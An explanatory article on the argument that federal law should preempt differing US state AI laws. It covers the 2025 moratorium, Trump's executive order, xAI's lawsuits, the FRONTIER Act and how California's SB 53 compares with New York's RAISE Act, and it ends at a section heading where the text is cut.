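# The "patchwork of state AI laws" argument for federal preemption

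## What does the argument claim, and which state laws is it about?

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can make law on the same subject, and since 2024 several states have used that power to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI companies, think tanks and federal officials want Congress to stop or at least limit this state regulation. They argue that the state laws differ, that the differences burden companies selling one product across the whole country, and that federal law should therefore override the state laws. Supporters call the differing laws a "patchwork", which gives the argument its usual name.

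### How federal law overrides state law

The legal term for the override is preemption. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, the part of Article VI of the US Constitution that ranks valid federal law above state law.

Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not enforce laws of a certain kind. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating an airline's rates, routes or services. Preemption can also be implied. If the statute has no such provision, a court may still infer that it overrides a state law, either because the two conflict or because Congress meant federal law alone to govern the whole field.

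Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, are among the most active supporters of preemption for AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes a "presumption against preemption," under which courts do not read a federal statute as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. Lawyers disagree about how far the presumption applies once Congress has written an express preemption clause, but the presumption gives Congress a reason to be explicit.

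A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum. A floor does little to prevent a patchwork, because states can still add different requirements on top of it. Supporters of the argument nearly always ask for a ceiling.

Supporters of preemption do not always ask for federal rules. Congress could replace the states' AI laws with a national standard, which would give companies one set of duties instead of several. It could also pass a moratorium, a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules in their place. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. A moratorium alone leaves companies subject to whatever other law already exists. Frazier and Thierer think that is acceptable, and point out that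 Congress did much the same in the 1990s, when it barred certain state telecommunications rules and internet taxes without replacing them with a new federal regime.

Such a moratorium would leave in place generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, which cover AI without singling it out. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state privacy law that binds every company handling personal data. The moratorium would not affect that law, but if the state amended it to require impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could block the amendment and leave the rest of the law in force.

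### The premises

Supporters put the argument in different ways, but most versions follow roughly this chain:

1. States are passing many AI laws. (Factual.)
2. The laws differ from one another. (Factual.)
3. The differences cost companies money and time, above all start-ups. (Factual.)
4. That cost slows American innovation in a race with China. (Factual in form, but a forecast, and "race" is already a judgment.)
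5. Only Congress can supply one rule for the whole country. (Partly law, partly judgment.)
6. So federal law should override the states' AI laws. (A judgment.)

Anyone could check the claims about the number of laws, their differences and their cost by counting statutes, comparing texts and asking companies what they spend. The claim about China is harder to check because it requires knowing how fast American companies would have moved without the state laws. As a matter of law, Congress is the only legislature that can bind all fifty states. Whether the states could get close enough to one rule by copying each other is a prediction about politics. Someone could accept every factual premise and still reject the conclusion because they think what a particular state law protects is worth its cost.

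The claim about cost also combines two different problems under the word "patchwork." The first is conflicting duties: a company cannot meet two states' duties at once, so it has to change its product from state to state or leave a market. The second is cumulative burden, where a company can meet every state's duties together but has the added cost of hiring more lawyers to do so.

### Who has made the argument

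On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's call for proposals for an AI Action Plan, a national AI strategy, and listed preemption first among its proposals. It asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills then before state legislatures, and warned that "this patchwork of regulations risks bogging down innovation" and undermining America's lead. It also argued that state laws would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies.

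OpenAI's request was narrower than this language suggests. Companies would join a voluntary partnership with the federal government and share information about their models through a single "front door" at the Department of Commerce. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. The only state measure OpenAI names is California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed more than five months earlier.

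In May, Frazier and Thierer (2025) made a broader case in *1,000 AI Bills*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. They describe most of the state bills that would regulate AI as responses to "hypothetical concerns", and they worry as much about vague terms as about terms that differ between states. Companies can't be sure how a court will interpret phrases like "reasonable care" and "substantial factor", and the uncertainty grows when several states adopt such phrases with their own definitions of "developer". Large companies can cope with this more easily than start-ups can, and open-source developers, who give their models away, often have nobody to handle compliance.

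Frazier and Thierer also quote a Democrat, Colorado's governor Jared Polis. When he signed his state's AI law in 2024, he warned that a patchwork would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and urged Congress to preempt it. He is probably the most useful person to quote in support of the argument, because he did not oppose regulation on principle and had just signed the law himself. The two also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told a Senate committee that week that he found it hard to imagine how his company would "comply with 50 different sets of regulation".

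Their remedy is an express federal ceiling with few exceptions, perhaps for local policing and education. If Congress could not pass that quickly, they would accept a "learning period" moratorium on new AI rules. Any light federal requirements, such as minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems, could come later. They call these details "secondary" to removing the states' power to regulate, so the order is part of their proposal.

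By December 2025 the argument was official policy. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by stating that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and that start-ups are the worst affected. It calls on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until Congress does, for federal action against the most onerous state laws.

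Fifty legislatures can produce fifty different regimes, but they don't do so "by definition", so one has to check how many they have produced and how much those differ. The purpose clause also contains two complaints that don't depend on differences among state laws. One is that state laws push "ideological bias" into AI models, with Colorado's law as the example, and the other is that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Both would apply to a single state law even if the other forty-nine states had passed nothing or had copied it exactly.

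### Colorado and laws on uses of AI

The state laws in dispute fall into two groups. Some regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, and apply to ordinary employers, banks and landlords as well as technology companies. Others regulate the development of frontier models and apply only to the companies that build them. A federal override could treat the groups differently. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts suggested preempting state rules on the training, testing and deployment of frontier models while letting states regulate uses such as job interviews. He expected the boundary to be hard to draw in practice.

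The usual example of a law on how AI is used is Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covers developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them, if they do business in Colorado. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Both developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination", which the statute defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability.

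Most of the text describes what reasonable care involves. A developer has to give its customers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and testing, and publish a summary of how it manages the risk of discrimination. If it learns that a system has probably caused discrimination, it has ninety days to tell the state attorney general and every known deployer. A deployer has to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. It also has to notify people before the system helps decide something about them. If the decision goes against them, they are entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Companies that do all this are presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general can try to rebut that presumption.

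Some provisions of Colorado's law address the patchwork complaint. An impact assessment completed for another law also counts in Colorado if it is reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one Colorado requires. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees can skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement on their website if they do not train the system on their own data and meet a few other conditions. They must still use reasonable care and send the notices.

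Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer-protection law, and a New Mexico Legislature briefing lists the penalties as fines and injunctions. A company has a defence if it finds and fixes the violation itself and otherwise follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

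In May 2026, before any of these duties took effect, Colorado replaced the act with SB 26-189, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls narrower in *A view from DC*. The AI company xAI had sued to block the original act about five weeks earlier. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers must still give deployers documentation. Deployers must notify people, explain an adverse decision in plain language within thirty days, correct wrong data, and provide human review on request. The official summary lists no annual impact assessments. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before going to court. Documents from 2025 that cite "Colorado's AI law" as a burden are therefore referring to the original act, which companies never had to follow.

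### California, New York and laws on frontier models

California's SB 1047 was the first prominent attempt to regulate frontier models. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that it would also have applied to companies spending $10 million to modify one. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024). The bill would also have made developers liable based on testing standards that Roberts, a Bloomberg Government contributor, considered ambiguous and underdeveloped. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it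 as failed.

Frazier and Thierer objected to SB 1047 mainly because so many leading AI companies are in California. A rule for them is in effect a rule for the country, written by a legislature that most Americans do not elect. This objection is serious, but it is close to the opposite of the patchwork complaint. If California's rule had become the national default, companies would have had a single standard to follow.

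After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). SB 53 followed and became law on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces parts of it to the group's report. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it requires developers to publish a safety framework, release transparency reports about models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report violations. The law covers "frontier developers", and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional obligations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier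 AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) also covers the safety of frontier models. Frazier and Thierer attacked it in May 2025, while it was still a bill. It would have required every qualifying lab to undergo a yearly outside inspection of its compliance with development standards that they considered extensive and ambiguous. They imagined a handful of states passing equivalent laws, with labs having to find different auditors in each state to evaluate them on different metrics. Those audits would be expensive, but the burden would be cumulative, since a lab could pass all of them. AI Law Tracker, a compliance site, now lists the RAISE Act as enacted and effective 1 January 2027, the same day that Colorado's new duties begin.

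## How has the argument fared in Congress, the White House and the courts?

Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have pursued it through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and several stand-alone bills. Congress has not passed preemption in any form. The proposals have shifted from a plain ban on state AI laws to offers of federal rules in exchange for preemption.

### The 2025 moratorium

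The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act by one vote on 22 May 2025. Section 43201 would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing existing or new laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology, laws whose main purpose and effect was to clear the way for AI, and reasonable fees that covered a state's costs. These exemptions were narrow. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) points out that a near-final draft spared state rules on buying AI only if they streamlined procurement in a way that helped adoption. The moratorium would have set no federal rules to replace the state ones.

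Supporters put the ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, while most bills need sixty votes to get past a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision in such a bill if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally. The ban has no obvious effect on the federal budget.

In early June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the provision to get around this problem. States would have to observe the moratorium to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal broadband fund. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *The moratorium fight continues*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, called the new broadband money "a fig leaf" and expected the Senate parliamentarian to reject it, but a version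 of it survived her review.

By then Republicans were opposing the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said it would destroy federalism for ten years, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted it out of the bill. A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to remove it, and Republican governors joined them later in the month.

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the Republican critics. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, likeness or voice. The likeness exemption mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects recording artists from AI imitations. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that she also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get past Cruz.

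The deal lasted about a day. That same evening, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argued that the text would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The text listed these laws as examples of generally applicable laws, but exempted such laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is almost entirely about AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

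The condition could also be read as applying only to the last item on the list, the common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely, because a comma separated the condition from the whole list and because judge-made common law is too general to single out AI. Even if a court had eventually agreed with Blackburn's reading, companies could probably have sued to block the state laws in the meantime.

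On Monday, advocacy groups presented the analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, allies of President Trump outside the government, reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. That night she abandoned the deal and signed on to an amendment deleting the moratorium. Cruz then gave up and endorsed the amendment too. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on 1 July, with both senators voting in favor (Tene 2025, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*).

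The vote count exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, said afterwards that Republicans voted together to save face once it was clear that the provision would lose, rather than put their split on record. That seems plausible. Four Republicans voting with the 47 members of the Democratic caucus would have been enough to remove the moratorium, so even a narrow loss would have given its supporters reason to hide the margin. Within days, Representative Brett Guthrie said he would pursue preemption by another route, as Cruz had already said he would.

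The senators also did not vote on whether a patchwork exists or what it costs. Blackburn had been willing to accept five years of preemption if it left alone the laws she cared about. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would have passed, which fits how Blackburn behaved. The Republican Senate was not prepared to override so many kinds of state law at once without replacing them, which is a problem for the moratorium more than for preemption in general.

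### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in November, when Trump asked Republicans in Congress to put a single federal standard into the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, or pass it separately. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), a libertarian magazine article that supported the effort, was pessimistic about its chances. Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed it in the House, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Outside the budget process, supporters also needed sixty Senate votes, so they had to win over Democrats. They still lacked support from Hawley and Blackburn. The defense bill went ahead without preemption.

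Meanwhile a draft executive order had leaked. The White House held it back after Republican lawmakers objected, but on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The text in the Federal Register gives federal agencies these tasks:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws. Possible grounds include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.
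- The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days, identifying "onerous" laws and any that the task force should challenge.
- Commerce must also make states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It has 90 days from the publication of Commerce's list to begin.
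- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must issue a policy statement within 90 days on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

An executive order cannot itself void a state law, because it is only the president's instruction to federal officials, not a federal law under the Supremacy Clause. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) says that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

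Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with powers Congress has given them. The FCC's powers cover communication by wire and radio, and probably do not extend to the reporting duties of AI developers. The FTC Act has no express preemption clause, so the FTC would have to rely on implied preemption and argue that a company could not obey the state law without deceiving its customers. A policy statement would explain that theory but would not bind a court.

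The FCC's task is the only one of these aimed directly at the patchwork, since its standard could replace several disclosure regimes with one. The FTC's task belongs to the order's separate complaint about ideological bias, which doesn't depend on differences between states. On BEAD, Trump told Commerce to describe how a "fragmented" set of state laws threatens broadband deployment, which assumed the threat before Commerce had evaluated the laws.

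The Justice Department set up its task force on schedule, through a memo dated 9 January 2026. Commerce's evaluation was due on 11 March. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that Commerce was supposed to identify laws before referring them to the task force. The FCC's deadline and the BEAD penalty also depend on Commerce's list of laws. On 24 April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* said only that the evaluation had been due. It remains unclear whether Commerce ever published it.

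ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, despite Trump's warning against it six months earlier. Some legislatures may still have dropped or softened bills for fear of losing federal money, which would not show up in a count of the laws that passed.

### The lawsuits

The federal government's first court challenge to a state AI law was against Colorado's, the only one that Trump's order named. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April 2026 to block SB 24-205, the state's original act on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April.

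The Justice Department (2026) objected to Colorado's law under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how states may treat people by race or sex. It did not argue that the law differed from other states' laws. It objected that the law required companies to prevent disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, even when nobody intended it. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

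A ruling on those grounds could have removed one part of the patchwork, but it would not have supported the argument that companies need a single rule. Congress could not fix the defect by applying Colorado's terms nationwide, because courts hold the federal government to much the same standard of equal protection. In the announcement, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate did raise the patchwork argument's concern with competition, saying that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers to innovation, but this was a reason for wanting to win the case rather than a legal claim.

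No court ruled on the claim before Colorado replaced the law in May with the narrower SB 26-189. The law was already in political trouble when xAI sued. Colorado's governor had been uneasy about it since signing it, and Kraus wrote on 10 April, a day after the suit and two weeks before the Justice Department stepped in, that the law had a good chance of being amended soon. The litigation may have added pressure, but it set no precedent that other companies could use against other states.

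xAI's next case was against Minnesota, which had banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate parts to images of people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* sets out the record. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and claimed that it violated the First Amendment by restricting speech according to its content and by covering too much of it. On 31 July the court refused a temporary restraining order, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

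On 4 September the court also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the ban while the case continued. It again cited the delay, found no irreparable harm to xAI, and held that the balance of harms and the public interest "steeply" favoured Minnesota. It did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. xAI appealed the same day. The ban remains in force for now, and its constitutionality is undecided.

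xAI's speech claim doesn't depend on any difference between Minnesota's law and another state's. Of the grounds that Trump's order suggested for the task force, the one closest to the patchwork complaint is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Justice Department did not choose it for its first case.

### Federal bills in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the three-page legislative framework that Trump's order had called for. According to Kraus, the framework recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, and unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

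This would go well beyond removing inconsistencies. The rule on lawful uses could override requirements for annual assessments of AI hiring tools, for example, even if every state had the same ones. Congress would not necessarily replace them with a federal version. The White House opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards.

Under the framework, states would keep their zoning powers over data centers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children. Kraus finds the protection for children ambiguous. If "generally applicable" has its usual legal meaning, a state could enforce a broad child-safety law against an AI company but might be unable to enforce one written specifically for chatbots. Trump had promised in his order not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws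 on child safety. Blackburn's deal had failed over nearly the same problem nine months before the framework.

On 4 June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered more in return for preemption. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate the use and deployment of AI.

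A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), said the draft would override state provisions including part of a California law on watermarking AI content and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. His group had already begun running ads against the draft in Trahan's home state.

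Obernolte and Trahan then separated the safety provisions from the rest and narrowed the preemption. They introduced the result on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with duties that increase with the company's revenue and spending on AI. The largest developers would need ongoing assessments by a federally licensed independent organisation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

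Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, laws on using and deploying AI, protections for minors, and rules for government purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive this version because that law is not about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets.

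The bill's preemption covers more developers than its federal duties do, although the sponsors describe the two as matching. The federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, while section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state therefore could not require a catastrophic-risk audit from a smaller developer that is exempt from the federal duties. The word "new" is also ambiguous. A company could argue that it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, and a state could answer that its existing law is not new. The July bill preempts less state law than the June draft, but its preemption has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's ended after three years.

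The narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also complained that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no action after that.

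In September, Senate negotiators had their own draft. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Preemption was now being offered in exchange for fairly strict federal regulation, a major change from the previous year's moratorium.

The bargaining changed again when Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. They take control in January 2027. Writing on 1 December in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) called strong safety and transparency requirements "table stakes". Such requirements had once seemed the most that a Republican Congress would allow. She is revising the FRONTIER Act to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest AI companies, make developers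 report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. If the new majorities also replaced the bill's ceiling on state rules with a floor that states could exceed, companies would have a national minimum but not the single rule that supporters of the patchwork argument wanted from Congress.

H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so any later version would have to be introduced as a new bill. Trump can also veto any bill the new majorities pass. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork to remain after the midterms but think the elections could still lead to a federal standard.

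## How large is the burden of differing state laws?

Supporters of preemption usually measure the burden by counting bills. In 2025 they cited "more than 1,000" bills, which was an accurate count. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, lists 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws for that year, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Other trackers define an AI law differently and get different totals. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number of new laws in 2025 at roughly 100, while New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159.

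In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, the center's director counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, 2026). California and several other states were still in session, so the full-year total will be higher.

Counts of bills for 2026 vary more. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of over 800 by 20 March. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a weaker source, gives 1,561 through March. Legislators are still introducing many bills, but the number of laws they pass seems to have levelled off.

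### What the 1,000 bills contained

A bill costs a company little unless it passes and requires the company to do something. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills during the fight over the moratorium and found that roughly 40% were not really about AI (*Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, 2025). About 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some of them helped the industry. Roughly 80% of state bills never become law.

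At these rates, 600 of every 1,000 bills are about AI, 60 of those would place specific requirements on developers, and about 12 of those 60 would pass. This assumes that a demanding bill is as likely to pass as one that sets up a study committee, which seems doubtful because companies lobby harder against demanding bills. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so of the state bills proposed each year mattered for frontier AI development, and he expects the vast majority of those to fail.

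Other counts suggest that Adler has the right order of magnitude. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, close to Adler's 600, though the categories differ. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, found that 26 of 136 laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. That is about twice the estimate of 12, but far below 1,000.

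Adler's filter counts only requirements on developers, so it leaves out the duties that many state laws place on businesses that use AI, such as employers and insurers. These laws can be expensive for a regional bank even if they require nothing of OpenAI.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants broad federal preemption, but he reached a similar view of the 2025 bills. In *What's up with the States?* (2025), from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the vast majority "not worthy of concern". Many required a state agency to write a report, or penalised people for spreading malicious deepfakes, which existing law often already covered. He thought several dozen would really regulate AI. Bills of the type he had feared most, modelled on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, had appeared in nearly 20 states early that year and failed in almost all of them.

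By January 2026 Ball was more worried. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), also from Hyperdimensional, he wrote that there were now too many substantive bills for him to cover individually. They dealt with liability, pricing algorithms, chatbots, child safety and more, and states were taking several approaches to each subject. Under "transparency", for example, a Missouri bill would have made anyone sharing an AI-modified image label it, while a New York bill would have made developers list the web address of every source of training data.

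Ball described three possible outcomes when states pass their own laws. States sometimes converge on nearly identical laws. Sometimes they settle on a few models, and companies follow the strictest one nationwide, which is how he thinks privacy law works. Occasionally their laws vary too much to fit into a few groups, creating a true patchwork, and he thought this was "perhaps even likely" for AI.

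Ball was writing about bills, two weeks into the year, and the laws that states had passed by July look less chaotic. Brennen reports that legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and enacted 14. Most of the 14 build on the 2025 California and New York laws, with warnings that the chatbot is not human and rules on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors. They differ more on age verification and parental supervision, where Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter. For chatbots, Ball's second outcome seems closer to what has happened than his third. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) nevertheless calls the compliance landscape "increasingly fragmented", and a chatbot company with users in all 14 states would have to check each state's law.

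### Conflict, accumulation and uncertainty

Companies would have the strongest complaint if states imposed conflicting duties, for example if one state required chatbot companies to collect identity documents to check users' ages and another banned them from doing so.

Clear examples of state AI laws that conflict with each other are hard to find. In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, published in June 2025, O'Donoghue knew of no case in which a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at the same time. O'Donoghue opposed the moratorium, and most of the laws now in dispute had not yet passed. But supporters of a moratorium have good reason to publicise a real conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, a brief in favour of a moratorium, warns of "contradictory operational demands" but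 does not identify two laws that make them.

O'Donoghue accepted that the laws impose a cumulative burden. Colorado and Utah had different disclosure requirements, so a company would need a separate compliance process for each, which would cost start-ups proportionally more.

A single state's law can also burden companies by creating legal uncertainty. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and defines therapy to include services designed to "improve" someone's mental health. Ball asks how a general-purpose chatbot is supposed to respond to a user who feels lonely and wants help cheering up. Differences between states add to the uncertainty, as Frazier and Thierer warned, because a court ruling on one state's wording may not settle the meaning of another's.

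### One frontier developer in California and New York

Comparing the two best-known frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, is a direct test of how large the burden is. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act, as amended in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both impose their heavier duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) and on *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis of the final text by the law firm Cooley.

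| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Can one effort satisfy both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish how the company "approaches" a list of risk-management topics | Publish how it "handles" essentially the same topics | Yes, with one document |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing it, or of having grounds for a reasonable belief | Yes, if the company works to New York's deadline |
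| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No, the company faces both |
| Registration | None | File ownership and contact details, renew every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York only |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No equivalent | California only |

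A developer could therefore write one framework, publish it once and run one incident-response process. It would still have to report incidents to two agencies, but both laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so the reports could be nearly identical. A developer could report to New York on the third day and still have twelve more days to investigate before California's deadline. New York's shorter deadline would create the same pressure to move quickly if California had no law.

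Some lawyers emphasise the differences more than others. Cooley considers a harmonised approach to compliance feasible. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call provisions such as the 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's law. A 72-hour deadline is harder to meet than California's 15-day one, but a company that meets it will also have met California's.

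This similarity is recent. As first passed, the RAISE Act required yearly independent audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments, and the legislature replaced much of the text with language from California's law. IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026) calls this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California.

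The similarity between the two states' laws may not last. The RAISE Act lets New York's Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules. Illinois has also gone beyond both states. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reports that the governor signed an annual audit requirement on 6 July. Fox-Sowell's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for New York to require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. If the proposal passes and Illinois does not accept those auditors' work, developers will be close to the situation Frazier and Thierer imagined in 2025, in which they pay different auditors to examine the same model. Developers would avoid most of that cost if the states accepted each other's audits, but each state would have to agree to do so.

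### A small firm selling hiring software

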